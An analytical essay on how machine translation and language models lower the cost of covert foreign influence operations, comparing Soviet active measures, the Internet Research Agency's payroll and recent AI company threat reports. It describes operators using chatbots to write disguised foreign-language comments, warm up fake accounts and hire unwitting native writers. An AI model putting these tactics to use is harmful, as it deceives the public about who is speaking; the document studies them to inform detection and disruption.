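# How machine translation changes the economics of foreign influence operations

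## What an influence operation pays for, and where language comes in

A foreign influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or politics in another country while hiding who is behind it. The Soviet Union ran such efforts for decades, using forgeries, planted press stories and front organisations, and called them "active measures". In the 2010s the most notorious operator was the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg whose staff posed as ordinary Americans on social media. Today's operators include governments, state media, contractors and occasionally advertising agencies. Many of them use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They often need to write in languages they speak badly or not at all.

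Machine translation eases that problem. The term covers translation by any software, including a language model writing directly in a language its user does not know. How much cheaper does it make an operation, once you count everything the sponsor pays for? And does cheaper work bring more influence? These are separate questions, though people tend to conflate them. A sponsor who pays a tenth of the old price for text gains no influence if nobody reads it.

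Secrecy separates an influence operation from open state broadcasting. Anyone who watches RT, the Russian state's international television channel, can find out who pays for it. OpenAI's definition in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) requires that the people behind a covert operation not reveal their true identity or intentions. Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says only that operators "typically" conceal where the activity comes from.

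In practice, overt and covert influence overlap. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who fed Moscow's talking points to a local station, Radio Lengo Songo, where listeners took them for the work of Central African journalists. The operator also coordinated with RT and Sputnik, which broadcast under their own names. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), mapped about 3,000 of the channels that recurred most in the incidents it tracked in 2025. It classed 9.5% as official or state-controlled and 90.5% as covert, though most of the covert group are channels it calls "state-aligned" and cannot attribute to anyone. Channel counts are also a poor guide to audience size. In Anthropic's cases, content reached the widest real audience when state media distributed it over FM, shortwave, satellite and television.

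### The chain of work

In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) divide an online operation into ten phases, from acquiring assets (email addresses, accounts, office space) to surviving a takedown. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) recommends DISARM, a more detailed framework with sixteen tactics and more than a hundred techniques. Both frameworks are meant to help investigators find where they can disrupt an operation. A coarser division is enough for analyzing costs, but it needs a category for writing, which has no phase of its own in Nimmo and Hutchins's framework.

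An operation starts by choosing whom to reach. The Internet Research Agency tracked the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how much their members responded. More recently, an Istanbul technology company used Claude to help build a platform that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies from census and electoral data. Gathering figures like these takes little knowledge of the language. Working out which grievances people will respond to takes much more, because somebody has to read what people in the target country are saying to each other.

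Operators also need text, which they can write in their own language and translate, or pay someone to write in the target language. In 2020 the Internet Research Agency hired writers for PeaceData, a fake news site. It advertised on freelance job boards, paid the writers through PayPal without telling them who they worked for, and hired a professional translator. Nimmo and Hutchins classify these hires as "evading detection", which seems right because a native writer avoids the mistakes that give a foreigner away.

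One such mistake appeared on the website of the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that people in Russia were promoting with ChatGPT. An article about German politics referred to "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call the alliance the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours. OpenAI concluded that a machine had probably translated a Slavic original. Anyone who followed German news would have caught the mistake, which is why adapting a text is a separate job from translating it.

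Operators next pay for accounts and outlets, which need domains, phone numbers, profile pictures, and internet addresses in plausible places. The Malaysian platform ran more than 1,000 fake accounts on X and "warmed up" each one with normal-looking activity before using it. Little of this requires the target language except the short biographies, and operators botch even those. A Telegram channel posing as an American outlet promised its readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

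Distribution means getting the material in front of people. Some operators put little effort into it, as when Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. Others buy advertising, recruit real people or bargain with broadcasters. The operators in Bangui obtained airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. Money and contacts matter more than language in distribution, except when the operator has to hold a conversation, such as with a stranger who replies to a post or an editor who has questions about an article.

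Finally, operators have to report their results to the sponsor. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators, who probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, had ChatGPT draft and polish their work reports. Contractors have an incentive to exaggerate their success in such reports. Pamment and Tsurtsumia's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor behind a campaign of counterfeit European news sites. It found that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency exploited the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. Reporting also requires translation back into the sponsor's language. One of the Burke Institute's promoters repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian summaries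 of what the operation's German, American, French, Polish and Turkish channels were doing.

In practice, one person can do several of these steps. For *The Return of the “Doppelganger”*, explainer.one interviewed a recruit who translated, and later wrote, three to five articles a day and also posted them on an assigned site. The recruit's wage covered translation, writing and some of the distribution, so even a complete payroll would not show how much the operation spent on language work alone.

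### Counting the cost

Content cost is what an operator spends on writing, translating and reviewing material. Distribution cost is what it spends on getting the material seen, through accounts, websites, advertising, paid intermediaries and broadcasters. Each has a fixed part, which the operator pays once however much it produces, and a marginal part, which it pays for each additional post or language. For example, recruiting a German-speaking team is a fixed cost, while the time a team member spends on a comment is a marginal cost.

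Suppose an operation wants to publish 100,000 short posts in German. The figures below are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates.

| | Human writers | Language model with human review |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up in German (fixed) | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 100,000 posts (marginal) | $50,000, at $0.50 each | $15,000, at $0.15 each |
| Distribution | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $147,000 |

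The cost of content falls by 76%, from $70,000 to $17,000. Because content is 35% of the budget, the total cost falls by only about 27% (0.76 × 0.35), and would fall by no more than 35% even if content were free.

The fixed cost matters most for small audiences. If the operation wanted only 1,000 posts in, say, Estonian, and set-up cost the same, each post would cost $20.50 with human writers and $2.15 with the model. Operations may now find it worth spending an afternoon on languages that never justified hiring a team.

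The operator might also keep the budget at $200,000 and spend the $53,000 it saved on more text. That would buy about 350,000 extra posts and more than quadruple output, but the audience might not grow at all, because the posts would go out through the same accounts to the same followers.

Content's share of the cost surely varies between operations and would have to be measured. But language models have not eliminated the other costs. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI noted that the people it catches typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

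### From rules to language models

The first machine translation programs followed rules. In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating about sixty Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Linguists then spent decades writing dictionaries and rules by hand, and they had to repeat much of the work for each new pair of languages, which made the fixed cost of adding a pair high. Around 1990 a group at IBM tried statistics instead. Their program worked out how words matched up across a huge collection of human translations, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, and picked the most likely translation. Google Translate also used statistics when it launched in 2006. It built sentences from short phrases, and readers could usually tell where the phrases had been joined. In 2016 Google began moving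 it to neural networks, which take in a whole sentence before producing a translation, and the results became much more fluent.

Language models grew out of the same research but can do more of the job. They are trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text in many languages, and they learn to translate in the process. With earlier systems, somebody had to write the text first, and somebody who read the target language had to correct the translation, a task known as post-editing. A language model needs only an instruction, so an operator can ask in Russian for a sarcastic English comment in the voice of a retired bus driver, ask for the same thing in the German of a twenty-year-old, then paste in a stranger's reply and get an answer to it. The Burke Institute's promoters worked much like this. They prompted in Russian, mostly for comments in English, told ChatGPT to hide any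 linguistic clue that they were Russian, and used it to reply to posts by real users of Substack, a newsletter platform. Models tend to be worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on.

Josh Goldstein and five co-authors gave the first systematic statement of the cost argument in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, published in January 2023. They reasoned that if text gets cheaper, groups that could not afford an operation will be able to run one, and firms that sell propaganda will gain an edge. Operators who already have money could post more, vary the wording so that copied text no longer exposes them, and hold more one-to-one conversations than any troll farm could staff. The writing may also improve, especially for propagandists who don't know their audience's language or culture well.

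This was a forecast, published within two months of ChatGPT's release, when there were hardly any AI-assisted operations to check it against. Musser, one of the co-authors, later modeled the savings per post in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser cautioned that generating content is "only one part of the disinformation pipeline", and that for some operations it may cost less than maintaining fake accounts or finding the right channels.

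### Measuring how far an operation gets

Ben Nimmo, who has tracked influence operations for over a decade, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2024 that most of the operations investigators expose have reached almost nobody (testimony on openparliament.ca). Secondary Infektion posted hundreds of items across hundreds of platforms between 2014 and 2019, and as far as Nimmo could tell, no real person saw any of them. Operators also bluff about their impact. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency boasted that it had already interfered, but it had only about a hundred accounts on Instagram, which had already removed them.

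To tell the feeble operations from the serious ones, Nimmo published the Breakout Scale in 2020. It has six categories:

- Category One: the material stays in one community on one platform. OpenAI put the Chinese posts about data centres and tariffs here.
- Category Two: the material spreads to several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its first community on any of them. Anthropic gave this rating to a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, to little response from real readers.
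- Category Three: the material is on several platforms and real communities there pick it up. OpenAI placed the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end, since its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.
- Category Four: the material leaves social media, and mainstream outlets carry it uncritically. Anthropic rated the Radio Lengo Songo operation a Four.
- Category Five: a politician, celebrity or other prominent figure repeats it.
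- Category Six: it brings about a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

AI companies now use the scale routinely but apply it slightly differently. Anthropic rated a one-person operation in Bangladesh a Three because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI's description of a Three includes some sign of a real audience.

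Participants at a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment (2022) reported on pointed out that many operations start on several platforms at once, so presence on several is weaker evidence of success than it looks. They added that an operation with a narrow but important audience can matter without spreading at all. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar point about operations that try to build relationships and join communities instead of going viral. Measures of spread can miss these operations, which is a problem because language models make patient conversation in a foreign language cheaper.

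Even a perfect measure of spread would not answer the second question. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares six such frameworks and separates potential impact, which analysts infer from traces such as reach and engagement, from effective impact, where people act differently or change their minds. Showing effective impact often requires research on human subjects. Radio Lengo Songo's broadcasts rate a Four whether or not they persuaded any listeners.

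## Archives: what language cost Soviet active measures

The Soviet Union tried for decades to influence opinion abroad, and people did practically all of the translating. Its history should therefore show how much of a burden language was, but the evidence is patchy. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran most of the covert work, and the archive of its foreign operations remains closed. Much of the evidence comes from defectors, from files that allied services left behind, and from American agencies that wanted the public to take the threat seriously. Historians came to the subject late, and *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) describes it as a niche field before Russia interfered in the 2016 American election.

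### The $3 billion estimate

The usual figure for Soviet spending, $3 billion a year, comes from a study of Soviet propaganda and covert action that the CIA gave the House Intelligence Committee in February 1980. Time's early 1981 report *Moscow tries harder* put the total at $3.3 billion, or roughly $13 billion in today's money.

Journalists reported parts of the total. Time gave figures for radio, the news agency TASS and the Communist Party. U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980) added the cost of special campaigns in 1979, such as efforts to isolate the United States from its allies. Newsweek supplied the budget of Service A, the KGB department that planned active measures. If these figures don't overlap, they add up to about half of the total.

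| Component | Cost per year | Share of $3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Radio Moscow's foreign service | $700 million | 21% |
| TASS | $550 million | 17% |
| Special campaigns (1979) | at least $200 million | 6% |
| Communist Party's international activities | $150 million | 5% |
| KGB Service A | $50 million | 1.5% |

Nearly two-fifths of the money therefore went to a radio station and a news agency that worked under their own names. The State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) distinguished such propaganda from active measures, but said Moscow integrated the two closely. A figure of $3 billion for Soviet disinformation includes about $1.25 billion for open broadcasting and news.

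The estimate is also less firm than its many appearances suggest, because people have been repeating the same CIA figure for over forty years. *Going on the Offensive*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the figure of roughly $3 billion and credits the CIA. An internal CIA memo about how Newsweek came to quote one of the agency's officers, *Newsweek Article Entitled "The Soviets' Dirty-Tricks Squad" of 23 November 1981* (1981), traced almost all of the magazine's article to the 1980 hearings. The CIA also had something to gain from a large number. As U.S. News & World Report noted, the study reached legislators while they were debating whether to give the agency a freer hand in its own covert operations.

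The cost of Soviet active measures was hard to estimate, even impartially. The rouble had no market exchange rate, so any conversion to dollars involved guesswork. Soviet institutions also did several jobs at once. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected from Tokyo in 1979, gave an example in testimony published in the House Intelligence Committee's *Soviet Active Measures* (1982). Novosti, the second Soviet press agency, typically kept up to six journalists in a large country. Three would be KGB officers and one or two would be from military intelligence, which left only the bureau chief to do the journalism. Some of the money never passed through a government budget. The Soviet Peace Fund, which supported front organisations, took a day's wages from factory workers and the gate receipts from football matches.

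It seems safest to treat the $3 billion figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. None of its published components separates translators' wages from spending on transmitters, paper or air tickets, so the cost of language work has to be estimated from what is known about the staff.

### Who did the language work

Counts of the KGB's disinformation staff differ by a factor of fourteen. Newsweek reported that Service A had 50 full-time agents and a budget of $50 million a year, or $1 million per person, which seems too much even with printing and travel included. U.S. News & World Report, drawing on the same CIA study, described the 50 as technicians on a forgery squad. Schoen and Lamb's 2012 history of the American response, written for the National Defense University, counts some 700 officers in the disinformation bureaucracy, or about $71,000 each if the budget figure is right. Most likely,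 a few dozen people made the forgeries and several hundred planned and coordinated everything else.

Soviet forgers produced little text. The CIA told Congress in 1961 that it had found at least 32 forged American documents in four years, and in 1981 it put the number at four or five major forgeries a year. One competent translator could have handled that many documents. The forgers spent their time getting the paper, typeface, signature and bureaucratic style right.

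Radio needed far more language staff. According to Time, the Soviet Union broadcast 2,022 hours a week in 82 languages, against 1,818 hours in 45 languages for the American stations. Moscow's allies added more than 5,000 hours a week. Radio Moscow's $700 million a year works out to about $6,700 per hour of Soviet programming, or $8.5 million per language. These figures include studios, transmitters and electricity, so they are an upper limit on what the language work cost.

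The Soviets also published on a large scale. When Leonid Brezhnev visited India, they distributed a booklet about his life in 14 Indian languages. Their monthly magazine *Soviet Land* came out in 12, with almost eight times the circulation of its American rival, and their catalogue for Indian readers listed some 2,200 titles, including medical textbooks for as little as $1.10. Before machine translation, reaching people in many languages this way required presses, warehouses and permanent staff for each language, which only a large state could have sustained.

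The Soviets saved money by adapting their propaganda relatively little. The U.S. International Communication Agency, which ran American public diplomacy at the time, found that most themes in Soviet propaganda abroad also appeared in the domestic media. A translator could put an editorial written for Russians into Hindi or Swahili without considering what Indians or Kenyans might care about. One exception was Radio Moscow's English service, which was milder than the Soviet press and whose announcers tried to sound like those of the BBC or the Voice of America.

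Covert work needed people who could hold a conversation, and they took much longer to train. Levchenko studied Japanese language, history, economics and literature for six years at Moscow University. He then interpreted for visiting delegations and went to Japan about a dozen times before his posting there. The KGB recruited him in 1971, sent him to its intelligence school for a year, and put him on its Japanese desk. It then placed him at *New Times*, a Soviet magazine of international affairs, for almost a year so that he could pass as a journalist. He arrived in Tokyo in February 1975, aged 33.

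The KGB did not have to pay for most of this, because the university had taught him Japanese before the KGB approached him, and other Soviet organisations had already been using his Japanese for years. The state needed Japanese speakers for trade, diplomacy and espionage anyway, so the KGB could also use them for active measures. A sponsor with no such institute would have had to pay the whole fixed cost of the language.

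By 1979 Levchenko was acting head of the active measures group at the KGB's residency, or station, in Tokyo. He had five case officers, who ran about 25 agents and could call on others from a network of more than 200. Moscow sent three to five cables a day about active measures. Many were follow-ups, and Levchenko thought the residency carried out up to 100 actions a year. Some were large operations, while others consisted of asking an agent to mention something minor to a member of parliament.

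### Getting other people to write

By his own account, Levchenko, the Tokyo correspondent for *New Times*, sent the magazine one or two articles a month and held 20 to 25 clandestine meetings. The magazine appeared in seven languages but not in Japanese, so he was not writing for Japanese readers. Japanese journalists wrote the articles meant to influence them.

Four of Levchenko's agents were prominent journalists. One was a confidant of the owner of a newspaper that sold more than three million copies a day. Shortly before Levchenko took over as his handler, this agent had published the "will of Chou En-lai", a Service A forgery in which China's late premier seemed to reveal deep divisions among the country's leaders. The agent supplied an article that read like Japanese journalism and a place for it in a trusted newspaper. Media in most of the world then repeated the story, and foreign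 editors paid for those translations.

Moscow relied on this repetition. During the campaign against the neutron bomb, it told the residency to get the phrase "neutron Carter" into the Japanese press so that outlets elsewhere could quote it. The phrase was easy to translate, but Moscow wanted it to appear first in a Japanese newspaper.

Other operations needed no text. Levchenko told an agent with contacts in the foreign ministry that Italy was thinking of secretly selling a nuclear reactor to China. The rumour spread through the ministry, and Japanese military attachés in Europe reportedly received orders to check it.

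Recruiting native authors was an old method. *Target CIA*, an article the CIA produced in the early 1960s, counted six books and articles in a Soviet bloc campaign against the agency since 1959. Three came openly from East Berlin and Moscow. The other three came from ostensibly non-Communist sources, including Bob Edwards, a British member of parliament who co-wrote a study of the CIA's director. After President Kennedy's assassination, the KGB paid an American communist in New York to publish a book blaming a right-wing conspiracy, which came out within ten months.

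Front organisations, which posed as independent bodies, did something similar on a larger scale. The World Peace Council, the best known, had affiliates in 130 countries. Time observed that such groups gave TASS and Radio Moscow sympathetic Westerners to quote, so the quotations were already in good English or French. Levchenko had worked for the Soviet committee behind another front, the Afro-Asian People's Solidarity Organization. Its organisers settled the outcome of each congress in advance by preparing the papers and talking at length with the speakers. They also paid for everyone's air tickets, which may well have cost more than preparing the papers.

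### The AIDS campaign, step by step

The best-known active measure of the 1980s was the story that the American military had created AIDS. The campaign passed through at least three languages, and scholars have reconstructed enough of its chronology to show which stages took the most time.

The campaign began in India in July 1983, when the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter under the headline "AIDS may invade India". The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* summarises its argument: American experiments had produced the disease, the US military was conducting similar ones in neighbouring Pakistan, and so India might be next. The *Patriot* was an English-language paper and the letter-writer posed as an American scientist, so someone had to write a single letter in passable English. Because the KGB's archive is closed, nobody has established who wrote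 it or how many drafts it took.

Little happened for the next two years. The next firm evidence is a KGB message to Bulgarian State Security from September 1985, which blamed AIDS on American biological weapons experiments. The historian Christopher Nehring found it in the Bulgarian archive. History News Network's *Lessons From Operation 'Denver,' the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* calls it the earliest conclusive evidence of the KGB's role, though the KGB had most likely started the campaign by 1983.

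On 30 October 1985 the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* ran an article titled "Panic in the West". According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), it repeated the claim about Fort Detrick, the American army's laboratory in Maryland, and cited the *Patriot* as support. The story had now gone from English into Russian. Translating a letter to a newspaper takes a morning, so translation explains little of the 27-month gap between the letter and the article.

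As the campaign grew, the KGB and its allies drew on African resentment over the origin of AIDS. Western scientists placed that origin in Africa, which many Africans heard as blame for the epidemic, so the claim that the disease came from an American laboratory was welcome. Seeing that opportunity took some understanding of African opinion, which is a different skill from translating into African languages. Much of the continent's press published in English or French anyway.

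East German intelligence, the Stasi, meanwhile played a growing part in the campaign. Kramer's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* describes how the historian Douglas Selvage pieced together the division of labour from what KGB and Stasi officers told their Bulgarian colleagues between 1986 and 1989. In early September 1986, the Stasi's active measures division sent Bulgaria a draft plan for cooperation, ten months after the Moscow article and more than three years after the Indian one. The KGB and Stasi supplied forged documents and the testimony of supposed experts. The most prominent of these experts was Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, whose theory circulated in an English pamphlet at the 1986 summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe.

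By 1987, according to the count that American officials publicised, the story had appeared in more than 80 countries and over 30 languages. Translating it into that many languages was a modest task for the Soviet Union, which was already broadcasting in 82, and local newspapers that picked up the story paid for their own translations. The count also treats a Soviet broadcast that hardly anyone heard the same as a front page in a capital city, and it does not measure how many people believed the story.

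In September 1980 the KGB forged a US National Security Council document, which an American communist newspaper published as "Carter's Secret Plan to Keep Black Africans and Black Americans at Odds". TASS distributed the story and Soviet embassies passed it on around the world. According to the National Defense University history, the whole sequence took less than a month. The Soviets could therefore write, plant and distribute a foreign-language story in weeks, so a shortage of translators hardly explains the 27-month delay in the AIDS story.

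### Forgeries that gave themselves away

Bad English sometimes exposed an operation. In July 1984, shortly before the Los Angeles Olympics, the Olympic committees of eleven Asian and African countries received letters in the name of the Ku Klux Klan, threatening to lynch or shoot their athletes. The Soviet Union was boycotting the games and wanted other countries to join it. The CIA's *Alleged KKK Death Threats to Third World Olympic Athletes* (1984) lists nine reasons for suspecting Moscow, and the first two concern language. The letters had mistakes of grammar and syntax that a native speaker would not make. They also hyphenated "Ku-Klux Klan", following Russian rather than English usage. Besides, Klan groups usually gave the full name of their organisation.

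The other seven reasons would still have applied if the translation had been perfect. The sender knew the committees' correct addresses, in some cases including the post office box, which the Klan would have had trouble finding. The letters arrived just before the American secretary of state visited Malaysia with an international press corps. Soviet media picked up the story very quickly. None of the pro-Soviet countries in the boycott had received a letter, and the Klan had never shown any interest in Asians at the Olympics.

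American analysts were the ones who noticed the mistakes. Many of the letters went to countries where English was a second language, and a stray hyphen may not have made an official in Dakar or Seoul suspicious. The threats failed there anyway. Barbash (1984) reported in *U.S. Ties 'Klan' Olympic Hate Mail to KGB* that the letters had by then reached twenty nations and that, according to the US attorney general, none had given in. Better English would have made the letters harder to trace, but not necessarily more frightening.

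A second forgery, a US Army field manual dated 1970 and bearing the forged signature of General William Westmoreland, instructed American forces abroad to provoke left-wing groups into terrorism. It was convincing enough to spread through the Spanish and Italian press in 1978. Newsweek reported one flaw, a "top secret" stamp, which real field manuals never carry. A fluent translator would have made the same mistake unless he also knew the army's classification rules.

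Such errors may have been exceptional. According to U.S. News & World Report, the CIA considered Soviet forgeries nearly flawless and believed the forgers had mastered the style of American bureaucrats. A planted mark, rather than style, exposed one forgery. In 1986 a Czech diplomat asked Herbert Romerstein, an American official who specialised in Soviet disinformation, for a copy of one of his letters. Romerstein put a discreet mark on the copy he supplied. That August a forged letter bearing the mark and Romerstein's signature appeared, outlining a plan to exaggerate the deaths at Chernobyl.

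The KGB could also tolerate exposure. The State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* says that forgers expected the supposed author to deny a document as soon as it appeared in print, but calculated that a denial would never completely undo the damage. Some forgeries circulated only in private, where the supposed author might never hear of them. Mistakes in English mattered less when an operation needed only a few days of headlines.

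### Disagreements over effect

American officials disagreed about whether any of this worked. A CIA operations officer using the pseudonym Martin Portman told the House committee in 1980 that the fake field manual was convincing many people in the Third World and in some Western countries. The manual had helped Moscow suggest that the CIA was behind the Red Brigades, the left-wing terrorists who murdered the former Italian prime minister Aldo Moro. Portman's evidence was that a couple of Italian newspapers had questioned the charge while three or four had not. A colleague added that many Italians already believed the far right secretly controlled the Red Brigades. If so, the forgery gave them a document to cite for a claim they already half believed.

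Harry Rositzke, who had spent 25 years watching the KGB for the CIA, doubted that a journalist in Soviet pay could get a pro-Moscow slant past an American newspaper's editors. The two men were talking about different countries, so both may have been right. But Rositzke's objection was about editors, and better writing would not have overcome it.

A few cases had identifiable consequences. Indian publications, beginning with a Bombay weekly in the 1960s, accused the American diplomat George Griffin of working for the CIA. In 1981 Indira Gandhi's government signalled that his posting to New Delhi would be too contentious, and Washington withdrew it. The history by Schoen and Lamb also describes how Soviet diplomats spread a rumour in 1979 that the United States and Israel were behind the seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca. An announcer repeated it during a broadcast of a cricket match between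 India and Pakistan. Rioters then attacked the American embassy in Islamabad, and several people died. But students had already been planning a protest there, so it is hard to tell how much the rumour contributed.

The KGB's own judgments are little help in determining whether its operations worked. Levchenko described a story that his contacts passed to Japanese officials about a supposed split among China's leaders over the invasion of Vietnam. The KGB counted the operation a success because it believed the story would make the Japanese doubt Deng Xiaoping's hold on power, but it had not found out whether they did. Residencies had a strong incentive to assume success, as do the contractors who now write glowing reports for their sponsors.

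### Was language the constraint?

The English-language cases help separate language from the other things the Soviets paid for. The Soviets had plenty of English speakers, including announcers who could imitate the BBC, so if they had used local agents mainly for language skills, they should have needed them least in English. Yet they placed the AIDS letter in an Indian newspaper, the Carter forgery in an American one and the Kennedy book with a New York publisher. These intermediaries offered outlets that did not look Soviet. In the Japanese case, the same journalist supplied both the language and the outlet, which makes the language look more important than it was.

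In 1963 the Soviets gave the Kenyan news agency free equipment for receiving TASS bulletins. The Kenyans soon used it to receive Reuters as well, and a former journalist there said TASS copy arrived days later, too late to use. Translation may have caused some of the delay, but ideologists also had to clear Soviet news. TASS and Radio Moscow withheld news of the death of the former prime minister Alexei Kosygin for 36 hours, so even Soviet citizens first heard of it from Western stations.

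More languages did not bring a bigger audience, either. The Soviet Union broadcast in almost twice as many languages as the United States, but the acting head of the Voice of America said his station had more listeners. He was not neutral, and there were no ratings to check his claim against. Still, American officials who wanted more money from Congress had an incentive to say they were losing.

Language did constrain the Soviets in some ways. The Klan letters needed a native speaker to read them over. Serving India in 14 languages required 14 sets of translators, and doubling the Tokyo group would have required five more officers with years of Japanese. Translation software would have eased the first two problems but helped less in Tokyo, where officers spent their days winning the confidence of politicians and journalists. Levchenko said this could take weeks or months of pleasant conversation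 before anyone asked for anything.

Secrecy also slowed the work. An officer had to meet agents secretly, invent a cover story for each and hide the source of the money. One of Levchenko's recruits thought he was writing for a confidential newsletter that *New Times* produced for Soviet leaders, but no such newsletter existed. Recruiting him took money and a plausible story, and he didn't need to know any Russian or anything about the KGB.

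The Soviet Union was also an unusual sponsor because it had institutes full of linguists, and allied intelligence services could share the work. The work would have been harder for a small state, or for a contractor like the Internet Research Agency that had to hire its own English speakers. Cheap translation changes the most for sponsors like these.

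## Payrolls, indictments and leaked plans: what human operators cost

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer with large government contracts, financed the Internet Research Agency as a private business. It had no state institutes training linguists for it, so it had to find and pay English speakers in Saint Petersburg. DFRLab's *Matching Mueller's Explosive Indictment* (2018) points out that the agency's payroll leaked in 2014, four years before American prosecutors brought charges, and that anyone who could read Cyrillic could have consulted it.

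### The translator project

In 2014 the agency set up a "translator project" aimed at Americans. By July 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, more than 80 employees were working on it. Despite the name, their main job was to pose as Americans on social media.

The best-known budget figure for a human-run influence operation is $1.25 million a month. The Week's *The Russian digital agency Mueller indicted ran like 'a propaganda startup'* gave it as the agency's budget, and Defense One (2018) reported a project budget of more than 73 million roubles, about the same amount. The money paid for much besides interference in the 2016 election.

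*Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's filing in the case against the operation's chief accountant, Elena Khusyaynova, describes the finances in more detail. Her employers called the enterprise Project Lakhta. It comprised at least twelve companies, several of them news agencies, and its targets included Russians, Ukrainians and EU citizens as well as Americans. It spent about 720 million roubles in 2016 and 733 million in 2017, or roughly $12 million a year. Monthly budgets rose from 60 million roubles in February 2017 to 114 million in June 2018. The money paid for salaries, office rent, rubbish collection, domain names, proxy servers, advertisements, bloggers, activists and online videos.

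Holt did not publish the wage bill, so any figure for the translator project's cost is a rough estimate. Meduza (2018), a Russian news site based in Latvia, put the agency's staff at about 500 and its costs at $1 million a month. That is $2,000 a month per employee, including rent and equipment, or $160,000 for a team of 80. Wages alone would have been lower. The agency advertised jobs at 40,000 roubles a month in 2014 and 2015, which for 80 people comes to 3.2 million roubles, or about $53,000 at the exchange rate Holt used. This is about 5% of what Project Lakhta spent in an average month of 2016. People who could keep up an American persona probably earned more, but even at double the advertised rate, their wages would have been only about a tenth of Lakhta's monthly spending.

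### From a month's pay to the price of a comment

To model the cost of a post, Musser worked out hourly wages from reports in BuzzFeed News and Fontanka, a Saint Petersburg news site.

| Evidence | Reported pay | Hourly wage (2022 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency job advertisements, 2014–15 | 40,000 roubles a month | $2.86–9.53 |
| Agency budget, 2014 | $5 million in cash for 600 staff | $3.62–5.44 |
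| Cyber Front Z, 2022 | 45,000 roubles a month | $1.41–2.78 |

The low end of each range assumes 240 hours of work a month (ten hours a day, six days a week) and the high end assumes 160. For the two salaries quoted in roubles, Musser also used the least and most favourable exchange rates of the period. For the job advertisements, the difference in hours accounts for a factor of 1.5 between the low and high ends, and the exchange rate accounts for most of the rest, because the rouble collapsed in late 2014. The same salary of 40,000 roubles was worth less than half as many dollars afterwards. Prigozhin's companies kept their budgets in roubles, so the rouble salary is probably the better guide to what they thought they were paying.

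The 2014 figure depends on a different guess. The agency had a budget of about $10 million and earmarked half for payment in cash. Musser assumed that all the cash went on wages, which gives an average wage of about $8,300 a year, before adjusting for inflation. Managers and programmers presumably earned more and writers less.

Cyber Front Z appeared in March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and seems to have had some link to the Internet Research Agency. It advertised on Telegram for commentators, spammers, content analysts, designers and programmers. According to Russia.Post, a journal of Russian affairs, a recruiter offered a Fontanka reporter 45,000 roubles a month when she asked about the terms. She took the job and found 100 people on her shift. Vice reports that each had to post at least 200 comments, or at least 20,000 between them.

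Musser's estimate of the hours looks too high for this job. The NZ Herald reported that the salary was for three to four shifts a week. If a shift lasted eight to ten hours, as Musser assumed, an employee worked 96 to 160 hours a month, which raises the hourly wage to between $2.10 and $4.60. A price per comment is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the length of the shift. An employee who worked 12 to 16 shifts a month and met the quota would have posted 2,400 to 3,200 comments, at 14 to 19 roubles (then 11 to 19 US cents) each.

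Musser's range for output, 5 to 25 posts an hour, also combines different jobs. The top comes from Cyber Front Z's 200 comments spread over eight to ten hours. The bottom comes from the 2014 BuzzFeed News report, in which people running Twitter accounts had to tweet 5 to 6.25 times an hour, equivalent to 50 tweets in a day of the same length. Other accounts fall in between:

- In 2013 the quota was around 100 posts a day, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.
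- A former employee interviewed by the Russian outlet Bumaga remembered about 200 comments and 20 news posts a day, as The Moscow Times reported. With the 12-hour shifts that the newspaper mentions, that makes about 17 comments an hour.
- Lyudmila Savchuk, who worked at the agency for two months in early 2015, described a day shift from nine to nine and a night shift from nine to six in an account published by DIIS, a Danish research institute. A few hundred people were always at work.

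These figures are management targets, and nobody has checked them against what employees posted. More importantly, many of them describe people writing in their own language. The 2013 recruits wrote about Russian politics and a summit in Saint Petersburg, and their manager wanted people only because Yandex, the Russian search engine, sometimes banned robots. Cyber Front Z's staff probably wrote mostly in Russian too. Someone producing 200 plausible comments in English or German will surely need longer, so these wages and quotas are a general guide to the price of trolling but may understate it for work in a foreign language.

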